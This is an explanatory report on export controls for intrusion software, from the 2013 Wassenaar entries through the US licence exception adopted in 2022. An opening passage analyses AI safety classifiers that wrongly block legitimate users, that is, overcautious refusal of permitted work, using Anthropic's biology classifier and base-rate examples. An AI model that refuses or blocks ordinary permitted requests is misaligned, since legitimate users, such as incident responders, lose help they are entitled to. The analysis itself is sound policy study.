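Providers can reduce such blocks a great deal. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, described benign uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Most of the benefit went to people who asked about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. A large fall in cybersecurity blocks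 could likewise help ordinary programmers but do little for incident responders. Outsiders could check this only if a provider published block rates by user group or type of task.

### Why most blocks can fall on legitimate users

If malicious requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be legitimate. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It then blocks 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate. The 5% is an assumed rate for requests and is unrelated to Anthropic's figure for sessions.

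The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 990 | 49,950 | 98% |
| Wrongly blocks 1%, not 5% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Wrongly blocks 0.1%, not 5% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| Catches 50%, not 99% | 495 | 49,950 | 99% |
| 10,000 malicious requests, not 1,000 | 9,900 | 49,500 | 83% |

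The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends mainly on how common malicious requests are and how often the classifier blocks legitimate ones. The proportion of attacks it catches hardly matters. To bring the share down to half, the provider would have to cut wrongful blocks from one in 20 legitimate requests to one in 1,000.

The classifier could still be worthwhile, even though in the original example it wrongly blocks about 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops. It would need to prevent more than 50 times as much harm by stopping a malicious request as it causes with an average wrongful block. Blocking help with an attack on a hospital could easily meet that test if the typical wrongful block sends a programmer to a slightly weaker model. The test is harder to meet if the attacker can get equivalent help from an open-weight model, or if many of the people blocked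 are responding to an ongoing break-in.

Anthropic argues that without its broad biology classifier, it would have had to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months. Many of the people annoyed by a classifier that blocks too much are still better off than they would be with no release.

A classifier's setting can be a bad choice even if the average number of wrongful blocks per malicious request stopped looks acceptable. Suppose the provider in the example could loosen its classifier so that it caught 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate ones. This would free 39,960 legitimate requests and let 90 more malicious ones through. The stricter setting therefore wrongly blocks 444 legitimate requests for each additional malicious request it stops, compared with the average of 50, so the provider would need a much stronger reason to keep it.

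## What did the 2013 Wassenaar rules on intrusion software control?

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted the 2013 rules to make it harder for repressive governments to buy spyware. After the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, a series of cases came to light in which governments had used surveillance technology against their own citizens. Ruohonen and Kimppa's *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) recounts that such cases first prompted the United States and the European Union to seek limits, and that human rights groups strongly influenced the decision to include intrusion software.

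Negotiators told Just Security, a website on law and security policy, that they had products such as FinFisher in mind. FinFisher and its competitor Hacking Team sold systems for secretly taking over phones and computers, and both said they sold only to governments. *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson's review for the digital-rights group Access, describes a FinFisher device that inserts spyware into files as people download them. In Turkmenistan, the device gave the authorities access to all international internet traffic.

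Before 2013, governments had few export rules that fitted intrusion software. Britain reportedly controlled FinFisher in 2012 because it used encryption, which had little to do with its dangers. On 4 December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement's members added three entries for intrusion software and one for equipment that monitors internet traffic, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2013).

### The definition of intrusion software

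The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015), which contains the 2013 entries, sets two tests that a program must meet to count as intrusion software.

A program meets the first test if someone "specially designed or modified" it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". The list gives three examples of these countermeasures. Sandboxing confines a program so that it can't reach the rest of the machine. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running stored data as code. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts programs at random locations in memory, so an attacker can't predict where to find them.

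To meet the second test, the program must take data from the device, change data on it, or alter the "standard execution path" of another program so that the other program runs instructions from outside. The payload in the freight company's break-in had been scrambled to get past antivirus software, so it would probably meet both tests if it copied files. Ordinary backup software meets only the second test, because it copies data without hiding. Ruohonen and Kimppa object that firewalls and antivirus programs also extract data, but most of these products would fail the first test because they don't hide either.

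The members excluded several kinds of software that might otherwise have fitted:

- debuggers, which let a programmer pause and alter a running program, and reverse-engineering tools, which help an analyst work out how a program functions
- hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine
- digital rights management, which restricts copying
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover a device.

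They did not exclude security research tools as such.

Much of the definition depends on the phrase "specially designed". The list puts defined terms in quotation marks but leaves this phrase unmarked, so it has its ordinary meaning, which each government can interpret for itself. Anderson instead treats it as a defined term that keeps out products with only an incidental use for intrusion. Other entries in the computer category are easier to apply. In 2013 the members also raised the threshold for fast computers from 3.0 to 8.0 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed. An exporter can calculate whether a computer exceeds that threshold, but no comparable measurement shows whether a program was designed to evade antivirus software.

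### Why the spyware itself needed no licence

The new entries all referred to intrusion software, but the members controlled the systems, software and knowledge used to make it or used with it, not the intrusion software itself. According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, experts involved in the drafting explained that controlling malware would have made it harder for researchers and antivirus companies to share samples. Under these rules, the freight company's responder could have sent the captured payload to a laboratory abroad without a licence.

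| Entry | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed or modified for the same tasks |
| 4.D.1.a | Software specially designed or modified to develop or produce those systems and that software |
| 4.E.1.a | Technology for developing, producing or using them |
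| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself |

Entries 4.A.5, 4.D.4 and 4.E.1.c were new. The other two already applied to controlled items throughout the computer category, so they automatically covered the new items.

Under entry 4.E.1.c, a company needed a licence to export the knowledge of how to build a piece of spyware, though it could export the spyware itself without one. The entry also lacks the words "specially designed", which limit 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, and its other terms are broad. "Technology", the export-law term for such knowledge, includes training and consulting as well as documents. "Development" includes every stage before serial production, from design research to testing prototypes.

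### Exemptions for published software and basic research

General notes at the front of the list exempted some software and knowledge from these entries. Software was exempt if it was in the public domain, meaning that anyone who had it could pass it on, subject only to copyright. Open-source tools generally qualified. Retail software was exempt if the supplier both sold it to the public without restriction and designed it for users to install without substantial help.

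The retail exemption also covered some spyware. BlackShades, which cost $40 for unlimited use, needed no licence in Anderson's reading, although state-affiliated hackers had used it against dissidents. FinFisher cost at least €1,170 per targeted device and came with extensive support. Anderson thinks it is reasonable to treat the two differently because the expensive systems are much better at staying hidden and other laws restrict the sale of cheap spyware.

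Technology was exempt if it was in the public domain or counted as basic scientific research, which the list defines as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles rather than to achieve a practical aim. A theory of why certain memory errors occur might qualify as basic research, but a method of getting past one product's sandbox probably would not.

These exemptions favour people who publish over people who share privately. That suits most academic research, but security researchers often keep the details of a flaw private until the software's maker has fixed it, so that criminals can't exploit it first.

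### The narrower rule for internet surveillance

In the same update, the members defined network surveillance equipment much more tightly. Entry 5.A.1.j covered only systems that could analyse the content of traffic on a "carrier class" network, such as a country's internet backbone, then extract selected parts and index them. A system also had to be specially designed both to search the results by personal details, such as names or telephone numbers, and to map the relationships of a person or group. Equipment designed for marketing or for managing network quality was exempt.

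Entry 5.A.1.j covered only systems that had all of these features, so each requirement excluded more products. A firewall that inspects traffic on a company's own network, for example, was clearly outside the entry. The intrusion entries, by contrast, mostly listed alternatives, such as generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and each alternative brought in more products.

Anderson found no indication that this precise definition covered most of the traffic-inspection equipment that had caused controversy when companies sold it to repressive states. For example, Anderson examined a monitoring system that the Italian company Area had planned to supply to Syria. It combined inspection equipment from Qosmos, storage software from Utimaco and Area's own analysis software, which could find relationships between people. Only the analysis software was likely to meet the definition.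 Inspection equipment also helps ordinary networks run smoothly and resist attacks, so a broader entry would have burdened many harmless sales.

### Three exports under the 2013 text

The intrusion entries work best for the products that prompted them. Suppose a spyware company sells a foreign government a control server, such as FinFisher's FinSpy Master or Hacking Team's RCS Server. The program on the target's phone hides from antivirus software and copies messages, so it is intrusion software. The company built the server to communicate with that program, so the server falls under 4.D.4 if sold as software and under 4.A.5 if sold as a machine. The retail exemption doesn't apply, because the company sells only to governments and provides extensive support. One contract to install a FinFisher infection system in Oman included 45 billable days of work. The company therefore needs a licence,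 as the drafters intended.

Teaching officers to run a controlled server would probably need a licence too, because 4.E.1.a covers technology for using the server, and training counts as technology under the list. The exception is the minimum instruction needed to operate a server whose export the government had already approved. Anderson concludes that user training and after-sales support would escape control because 4.E.1.c covers only development, but that overlooks 4.E.1.a.

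Penetration-testing frameworks such as Metasploit are harder to classify. Metasploit contains exploits that testers use to break into computers with the owner's permission. An exploit that defeats ASLR and runs instructions supplied from outside is intrusion software, and Metasploit helps to produce and deliver it, so it fits 4.D.4 about as well as FinFisher's server. The owner's permission makes no difference, because the entry depends on what the software is designed to do.

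Metasploit is exempt because its open-source release puts it in the public domain. A commercial framework has to pass the retail test instead, which requires it to be sold "without restriction". Anderson acknowledges that sellers may limit such tools to security professionals to reduce misuse, but doing so would fail the test. A seller who took this precaution could therefore need a licence that a less careful seller did not. Privacy International was unsure whether the rules would affect large developers of these products, and the US proposal of 2015 explicitly included such products. Anderson recommends that officials also consider a product's customers, marketing and legitimate uses. These would help distinguish Metasploit from FinFisher, but the entries did not require officials to consider them.

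The rules work worst for people who report software flaws. Suppose a researcher in London finds a flaw in a document reader made in Brazil. He writes an exploit that escapes the program's sandbox and opens the calculator, a harmless way to prove that an attacker could run any program. He privately emails the exploit to the maker with an explanation of how it works.

An exploit in a malicious document is intrusion software if it defeats a protective countermeasure and runs instructions supplied from outside the program. Someone can send the exploit without a licence because Wassenaar members did not control intrusion software itself. If they also send the script that builds the document, officials could treat the script as software for generating intrusion software under 4.D.4.

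The explanation is the larger problem. 4.E.1.c appears to cover it because it contains the information someone would need to develop the exploit. The exemption for public domain information doesn't apply, because he is keeping the explanation from criminals until the maker has a fix, and its aim is too practical for the basic research exemption. The list also exempts the minimum information needed to repair an uncontrolled product. That exemption would probably cover a description of the faulty code, but a complete method for escaping the sandbox may be more than the maker needs.

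The drafters did not want this result. They told Privacy International that the controls would not cover vulnerability reports, because a controlled item must be specially designed to create, deliver or instruct intrusion software. That reasoning works for 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, but 4.E.1.c has no such condition. Anderson argues that research into flaws is not necessarily development of intrusion software and urges officials not to read the rules so broadly, but the researcher would still have to rely on his government to show that restraint.

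If he did need a licence, he might wait weeks to report the flaw. British officials aimed to decide most applications within 20 days and 99% within 60, according to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*. He could avoid the delay by publishing everything at once, which would put the explanation in the public domain but also expose it to criminals before a fix existed. An incident responder could face the same choice when explaining to a colleague abroad how a captured payload evades antivirus software.

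### Did the definition describe ordinary security work?

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*, made the more basic objection that the definition describes common programming techniques, which defenders use as much as attackers do. Detours, a Microsoft library, redirects a running program's function calls to new code. Programmers use it to repair, monitor and debug software, and malware authors use it too. BlackIce, an early personal firewall, installed itself by altering how Windows ran. Software that repairs a program without stopping it may have to search memory for the addresses that ASLR has shuffled, which could count as defeating that protection.

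They did not think the list of exclusions could solve this. A debugger was exempt, but its component that diverts a program might not be if someone developed and shared it separately. New security tools also tend to combine existing techniques in ways that no list covers in advance.

The usual reply was that the two-tier structure protected this work, because the members had not controlled intrusion software itself. Bratus and colleagues answered that the structure put the controls in the wrong place. Security researchers make progress by automating what they once did by hand, so they need to exchange individual exploits and also the tools that find flaws and generate exploits. Automatic exploit generation, for example, searches a program for bugs and produces a working exploit for those that an attacker could use. A software maker with thousands of bugs can then fix the dangerous ones first.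 A tool that does this fits almost exactly the controlled category of software for the "generation" of intrusion software.

Some of their examples are weaker. Detours and BlackIce alter how other programs run, but that meets only the second test. Neither seems specially designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat protective countermeasures, and Anderson lists BlackIce, as personal security software, among the products outside the definition. He also places fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input to see whether it crashes, under the exclusion for debuggers. That seems reasonable for a fuzzer that only reports crashes, but less so for one that also produces working exploits, which Bratus and colleagues say the best tools must do.

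The two-tier structure therefore protected people who exchanged samples, but not everyone who built tools to produce them. Academic groups could use the public-domain exemption by publishing their exploit generators, but it didn't cover a start-up that kept its code secret. Bratus and colleagues note that start-ups often make such research prototypes reliable. According to Just Security, the two tiers may not have been separable, because a security auditor's rootkit may contain the code that installs it or communicates with it, and it is unclear when such code becomes a separate, controlled item.

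Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning roughly software designed to send out data it had not created, without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. Spyware has to send what it collects to its operator, so this definition would still cover FinFisher's product. It would leave out an exploit that only opens a calculator, as well as programs that plant or destroy data without sending any, which the 2013 definition included. Because the proposal depended on permission, officials would have had to judge a tester's data-copying tool partly by its intended use, which the code alone might not show.

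## Why did security researchers oppose the rules, and who defended them?

The argument over the 2013 entries intensified only when the United States tried to add them to its own law. On 20 May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, published a draft rule for public comment. The bureau normally issues Wassenaar changes as final rules without first seeking comment. In *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, Wolf (2016) told Congress that his department made an exception because officials drafting the rule had begun to fear that the entry on technology for developing intrusion software would seriously hamper defenders in government and industry.

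### What the draft added to the Wassenaar text

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence to send the controlled items to any country except Canada. It removed nearly every licence exception, and the main one left covered exports to the US government or on its behalf. It also dropped the Wassenaar list's exemption for retail software, so an off-the-shelf testing tool would have needed a licence only under the American version. The bureau said the entries covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

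The draft was harshest on zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed and usually does not know about. Officials would by default refuse a licence for any item that had or supported zero-day or rootkit capabilities. Applicants would have to explain how their product ruled these out, and the bureau could demand the relevant source code. Ruling out zero-day capabilities is hard for a testing framework that lets users load their own exploits, because it can run new exploits as well as old ones. Nearly every flaw a researcher discovers is also a zero-day until the maker fixes it.

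The bureau promised to look favourably on applications to export to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to established business partners in closely allied countries, though companies would still have had to apply. It also expected to issue broad licences covering certain customers and destinations, but described them only in general terms.

### What the department's answers changed

In June 2015 the department published answers to common questions. *Wassenaar Arrangement FAQ published*, a thread on the security company Bugcrowd's forum, reproduces several of them. The most important concession was that exploit samples, proofs of concept and other malware would need no licence. This should have calmed the fear that the rule covered every exploit sent abroad. The department also confirmed that researchers could take unpublished findings to an open conference, and that the Wassenaar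 exemptions for public-domain information and basic research applied to the technology entries.

The department also said that a researcher could send a software maker the technical explanation behind an exploit without a licence if both understood that the information would become public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, objected that many flaws reported to makers never become public, or become public only in part. The department's answer left out researchers whose reports lead a maker to fix a flaw without disclosing it.

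EFF thought that two of the answers contradicted each other. One allowed researchers to send working exploit code to a maker, while the other treated information on how to prepare an exploit for delivery as controlled. The answers were technically consistent, because the entries covered that information but not the exploit itself. But readable, commented exploit code contains much of the same information, so a researcher could not easily send the code without the information.

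### Who commented

The bureau received 264 comments by the July deadline, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript of a joint subcommittee hearing, *Wassenaar* (2016). The bureau later put the total at "almost 300". Wolf called virtually all of them negative. They came from technology and security companies, academics and independent researchers, energy and financial firms, and civil-society groups. Wolf grouped them by argument. Some writers thought that no country could implement the Wassenaar entries without seriously harming security, while others supported the aim and proposed exceptions or tighter definitions.

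### The delays that critics predicted

Large companies objected first to the burden on their own staff. Cheri McGuire of Symantec, the antivirus company, told the hearing that it would need a licence before it could discuss much of its research with an American employee in one of its foreign offices. Symantec then needed fewer than a dozen export licences, and its preliminary estimate was that it would need at least 1,000 under the draft rules. McGuire said an application took six months on average to prepare. The bureau estimated 58 minutes, but it was counting the work of submitting an application, while McGuire was counting the whole time needed to develop one.

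Microsoft's lawyer, Cristin Goodwin, said the company received over 1,000 reports of flaws a year and might need three to five licences to deal with each. That implies 3,000 to 5,000 licences a year for routine repairs. This figure is based on a separate licence for each exchange, so the broad licences the bureau had in mind could have greatly reduced it.

VMware, another software company, described a real case in which a researcher in Poland, working for a Dutch firm, found a flaw in its products. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, its programmers in India wrote the fix, and several of its American staff were foreign nationals. Iain Mulholland, its senior security engineer, listed the licences he thought this exchange would have required: two from Poland, one from the Netherlands, one from the United States to Canada, and several for conversations inside the American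 office. He was wrong to include Canada, which the draft exempted, and he omitted India, where the controls applied. With both corrections, the report would still have crossed several borders where the controls applied.

The person reporting a flaw might not know which borders the report would cross. In a July 2015 letter to the bureau, quoted by SecurityWeek, four members of Congress pointed out that researchers often write to anonymous addresses set up to receive such reports. VMware's address reached a rotating team, half of whom worked outside the United States or were not US persons, so a researcher would have had to find out who was on duty to comply.

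Delay would do the most damage during a live attack. Goodwin asked the hearing to imagine a German infrastructure company that suspects an intruder is still on its network and calls in an American firm. The firm needs to bring tools that can watch the intruder without being noticed, and she predicted that the attacker would remain for weeks while officials processed the licence. The draft supports her worry. A foreign business partner qualified for favourable review if it had a contract with the US firm, and the bureau's example was an established pattern of dealings, which a victim calling for the first time might not have.

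Another of Goodwin's examples was weaker. She described a researcher in the United States sharing a malware analysis with an American software company. Under the deemed-export rule, the researcher would need a licence only if a foreign national received controlled technology, and an analysis of how malware hides may not count as technology for developing it.

Critics also expected the rules to damage bug bounties, the payments that companies offer to outsiders who report flaws. Katie Moussouris of HackerOne, which runs such programmes, was one of the most prominent opponents. According to Hoffman, a journalist who covered the dispute, her side warned that an American who found a flaw in foreign software would need a licence before telling its maker. Mulholland thought researchers facing this burden would give up, publish the flaw, or sell it on the black market. These reactions are plausible,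 but in January 2016 they were still predictions about a rule the United States had not adopted.

### The harm that had already occurred

The best-documented case is Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in which researchers win prizes by breaking into current products. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, was due to hold the mobile-phone version at the PacSec conference in Tokyo in November 2015. Ruiu (2015), the conference's organiser, announced on 2 September in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* that the company had pulled out because its lawyers were worried about Japan's version of the Wassenaar rules. He called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

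The company gave the same reason. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes HP on the difficulty of getting import and export licences in real time, and reports that the company had spent more than $1 million researching the changes. HP's stated reason for withdrawing was therefore Japan's rules, not the American draft, and it did not say that Japan had refused it a licence. Threatpost reported that the contest would go ahead while Ruiu looked for another sponsor.

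Two other contests suggest that the difficulty was legal uncertainty more than an outright ban. In March 2015 the company sponsored Pwn2Own in Canada, which is also a Wassenaar member. The organisers told entrants beforehand to ask lawyers whether their exploits needed export authorisation (Help Net Security, *Pwn2Own 2015*). In August 2017, *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced a Zero Day Initiative contest in Japan for 1 and 2 November, a month before Wassenaar's members changed the wording that had supposedly driven the contest away.

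McGuire gave the hearing two more examples. Symantec was holding back a product already released in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do, and other American companies were withdrawing from international research on the advice of lawyers. She did not name the product or the other companies. The documented harm by early 2016 consisted of legal bills, delay and caution among large firms. That harm matters, but it is much smaller than the crippled incident response that critics had forecast.

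### The case for licensing spyware

Human-rights groups had helped bring about the controls and wanted to keep them. Human Rights Watch, Access, EFF and two other organisations joined Anderson in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (2015). They argued that lawsuits against surveillance companies had attracted attention but offered victims uncertain redress, particularly in the United States. A licence requirement, they said, would give officials a clear way to punish companies that sold without permission. The groups acknowledged that export controls were "not a panacea", partly because sellers in other countries would still be free to sell.

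They also criticised the draft in their comment, asking the department to restore the retail exemption, to allow broad exports of testing tools to non-government customers, and to apply the technology entry only when the recipient was a government or the purpose was military or police work. Privacy International likewise wanted licensing only for well-defined surveillance technologies, with explicit protection for research. The public dispute was therefore less a contest between researchers and human-rights advocates than it appeared, and EFF belonged to both groups.

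The groups' proposal for the technology entry would have made the restriction depend on the buyer and the purpose, not the tool alone. It would have exempted the Polish researcher's report to VMware while still covering a company that taught a foreign police force to build spyware. It would have worked less well for incident response, because many of the teams that coordinate it belong to governments, and a private company could still have needed a licence to warn one abroad. Phyllis Schneck of the Department of Homeland Security told the hearing that her department's response team worked with more than 300 counterparts abroad and had learned of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, from another government.

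Officials defended the intent of the rules. Ann Ganzer, who led the US delegation to Wassenaar, said the members had meant to control purpose-built suites that an operator uses to take data or control without the owner's knowledge. "That is what we thought we controlled," she told the hearing. By then, her government had stopped arguing that critics had simply misread the text. Wolf conceded that people could reasonably read it much more broadly, and Ganzer called many of the comments "right on the mark".

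The two sides disagreed about how the misunderstanding arose. Wolf said the department had shown the original idea to its industry advisory committees, which had raised no objection. McGuire replied that, as far as her company knew, no security firm had sat on those committees, and that the committees had seen different wording from the text Wassenaar adopted.

Whether such a control could work at all was a harder question. Congressman Jim Langevin asked about foreign availability, meaning whether the people a control targets can get an equivalent item elsewhere, and mentioned Singapore and China, neither of which belonged to Wassenaar. Vann Van Diepen of the State Department answered that export controls on dangerous pathogens had proved useful even though people could dig some of these pathogens out of their own gardens. This is a fair reply to the claim that availability alone makes a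 control pointless, but it does not address Wolf's point that this control, unlike most, would impair the country's ability to share defensive knowledge quickly.

### What experience abroad showed

Supporters could also point to countries that already had the rules. Van Diepen (2016) noted in his written testimony, *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, that most other members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy". Ganzer put the number at 31 of the 41 members. The European Union had adopted its version in October 2014.

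The industry witnesses offered explanations for the quiet in other countries. Mulholland thought those countries lacked security industries large enough to feel the effects, and Goodwin said 81% of the world's security companies were American. McGuire added that governments interpreted the entries very differently. If some read them narrowly, their experience would show only that lenient officials can make a broad text tolerable.

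VMware's evidence fits that reading. Over half of the reports it received in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries, including several small European research groups, and Mulholland believed that most would have needed a licence. No industry witness described a specific report that a researcher had withheld or a licence application that a government had refused. Perhaps European officials did not regard such reports as covered, or perhaps researchers did not know about the rules. Either way, the feared collapse in reporting had not happened, although researchers may have been relying on officials not to enforce the rules as written.

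### What the Hacking Team leak did to the argument

In July 2015, while the comment period was still open, intruders published many internal files from Hacking Team, the Italian spyware company that the drafters had wanted to control. According to the joint comment by Anderson and the human-rights groups, the files showed that its customers included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, as well as Sudan and Russia, which were under sanctions. These groups saw the leak as further proof that the trade needed a licensing system.

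Goodwin used the same leak to argue that licensing had failed. She told the hearing that Italy had put the Wassenaar control into effect and then given a licence to Hacking Team, whose software had gone to Ethiopia and Sudan. Her account does not establish whether those sales came before or after the licence, which matters because the control could not have stopped sales made before it existed.

The leak did reveal a weakness that better drafting could not fix. The 2013 definition fitted Hacking Team's product well, so Italy could have refused a licence, but it granted one. A precise definition determines which sales officials must examine, but those officials must still be willing to refuse. This gave critics a strong argument, because the rules threatened to slow down researchers who had done nothing wrong, while the company they were meant to restrain had permission to keep exporting.

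### Why Washington reopened the international text

At the January hearing, Wolf repeated that the department would not adopt the draft as written. The United States could still add its own exemptions, and Van Diepen seemed to prefer trying that first. The entries were in the least sensitive part of the Wassenaar list, which left governments considerable freedom in applying them, and no other member could veto an American exemption. Renegotiating the entries required the agreement of all 41 members, most of whom had seen no problem.

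The companies argued that a domestic fix would protect only information sent from the United States, not information sent back. Asked whether an exemption for transfers within a company would be enough, Mulholland said no, because VMware also needed reports from people outside the United States. The U.S. government could not exempt a researcher in Poland from Polish export rules, for example. Protecting both directions would require a change to the common text, which each member country would then have to write into its own law.

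Acting alone would also have hurt the United States diplomatically. Van Diepen testified that honouring export-control commitments was central to getting other countries to honour theirs, including on nuclear, chemical and missile technology. An American exemption wide enough to satisfy the critics might have looked like abandoning the technology entry while leaving it on the list. Pressure from Congress probably mattered too. In December 2015 more than 100 members from both parties had written to the president's national security adviser about the draft, and several used the hearing to demand renegotiation.

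On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to companies and trade associations that the United States had asked Wassenaar to delete the controls on technology for developing intrusion software. Her letter, quoted in Carnegie Endowment (2016), also promised further talks on the remaining concerns. In *Information Security Controls* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the comments had led the government to return to Wassenaar instead of amending its draft.

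The first attempt largely failed. In December 2016 the members agreed to minor wording changes but rejected the American requests, and Langevin said he was "deeply disappointed". Moussouris, who along with Mulholland had joined the talks as a technical expert, advised against panic and expected to try again the next year. In February 2017, the software industry group BSA and a coalition of security companies urged the new Trump administration to continue the negotiations and to keep the existing controls out of US law in the meantime.

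The negotiations continued through 2017. Moussouris wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill, that the United States was by then the only one of the 41 members that had not implemented the 2013 controls. She warned that the old wording could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world that year, by days or weeks. She did not say that it had done so in any of the 40 countries where the controls applied. Because the United States had not implemented the controls, researchers there did not need the new licences, but a US spyware company also needed an export licence only if some other export rule, such as those on encryption, covered its product.

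## What exemptions were added, and how do they work?

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted two activities from the control on technology for developing intrusion software: reporting software flaws and responding to break-ins. The United States had wanted the control deleted. People no longer need a licence to share knowledge of an attack with whoever has to repair the damage. The exemptions do not cover most of the controlled tools that testers and responders use. The United States dealt with those tools through a separate licence exception when it put the controls into force in 2022.

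Hinck reports that Moussouris praised the 2017 changes as fixes for the problems the security industry had complained about. Congressman Langevin and Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, also praised them.

### What changed in the Wassenaar list

The members left the definition of intrusion software alone and changed four of the five entries that refer to it.

| Entry | What it covers | Change |
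|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems and equipment for generating, controlling or delivering intrusion software | Narrower wording |
| 4.D.4 | Software for the same tasks | Narrower wording, and an exemption for software updates |
| 4.D.1.a | Software for developing or producing those systems and that software | None |
| 4.E.1.a | Technology for developing, producing or using them | Exemption for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |
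| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself | The same exemption |

The most important change is a note to 4.E.1 that exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the two technology entries. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging "necessary information" about an incident with the same kinds of individuals or organizations in order to address it.

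Both definitions depend on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange. The sender can be anyone, and neither side has to intend to publish the information. Under the amended list, the researcher in London could email the Brazilian software maker a full explanation of how his exploit escapes the sandbox, because the maker is responsible for fixing the flaw. The exemption also covers VMware's rotating response team, because it applies regardless of the members' location or nationality. The word "coordinating" extends the exemption to organisations, such as national response teams, that pass reports on to others.

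The exemption covers only technology, not tools. The London researcher's script for building the malicious document may still need a licence, because 4.D.4 has no exemption for disclosure. An automatic exploit generator may also need one, even if the recipient is a software maker that would use it only on its own products.

Some officials had never thought the technology entries covered ordinary bug reports. In July 2017, five months before the members agreed on the note, a British official's slides in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017) listed malware samples, bug bounty reports and open-source testing software as outside the controls. The slides gave penetration-testing software as an example of a controlled item. For governments that already read the entries this way, the note made existing practice part of the list, so researchers no longer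 had to rely on officials' restraint.

Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, which deal with tools, now have narrower wording. They originally covered products for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and now cover products for its "generation, command and control, or delivery". A laboratory program might imitate an attacker's server to record what a captured payload sends. Such a program arguably communicates with intrusion software without commanding it, so it fits the new wording less well than the old.

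The US government and Hinck both date this change to December 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's summary lists it among the changes made at the 2016 meeting, and the British slides of July 2017 already show the new text. It was therefore part of the modest result of the first round of talks. It may not have changed much in practice, since US officials answering a question about testing products in 2022 still described the two entries in the old wording.

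In 2017, the Wassenaar Arrangement's members added an exemption to 4.D.4 for software designed only to deliver updates or upgrades. Under the Arrangement's list, the update must run only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator, and the updated program must not itself be intrusion software or a 4.D.4 tool. The exemption helps with one of Bratus and colleagues' examples, software that repairs a running program. The two conditions stop a spyware company from claiming the exemption by calling its installer an updater. FinFisher's device for inserting spyware into people's downloads, for example, would fail both.

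A second note to 4.E.1 preserves governments' right to "ascertain compliance" with the technology entries. An exporter who relies on the exemption does not need permission first, but officials may later ask what the exporter sent, to whom and why. When the Bureau of Industry and Security copied the note into US law, it said it could request information about exempted items but did not intend to impose extra compliance measures. A responder would still be wise to keep a record of who received an exploit analysis and what they were repairing.

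### How the United States adopted the rules

The bureau published its new rule on 21 October 2021, almost four years after the Wassenaar members had agreed on the exemptions. It planned for the rule to take effect on 19 January 2022 but postponed the date to 7 March. On 26 May, it published a final version with corrections and a more detailed definition of government recipients. The bureau received 12 comments on the rule, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 draft, according to the final version in the Federal Register (2022).

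The rule adds the Wassenaar entries, with the notes and definitions, to the US control list and creates a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) in section 740.22 of the Export Administration Regulations. Without an exception, an exporter would need a licence to send the controlled items almost anywhere. ACE removes that requirement for most destinations and covers both tools and knowledge. The official online text, the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, current to 6 August 2026, shows no amendment to the section since May 2022.

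ACE sorts recipients by the country groups in US export law. Group E contains countries that the United States embargoes or treats as supporters of terrorism. Group D contains countries that raise other concerns: national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missiles (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). A country can be in several of these groups. China, for example, is in D:1 and D:5.

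An exporter can work through the rule as six questions:

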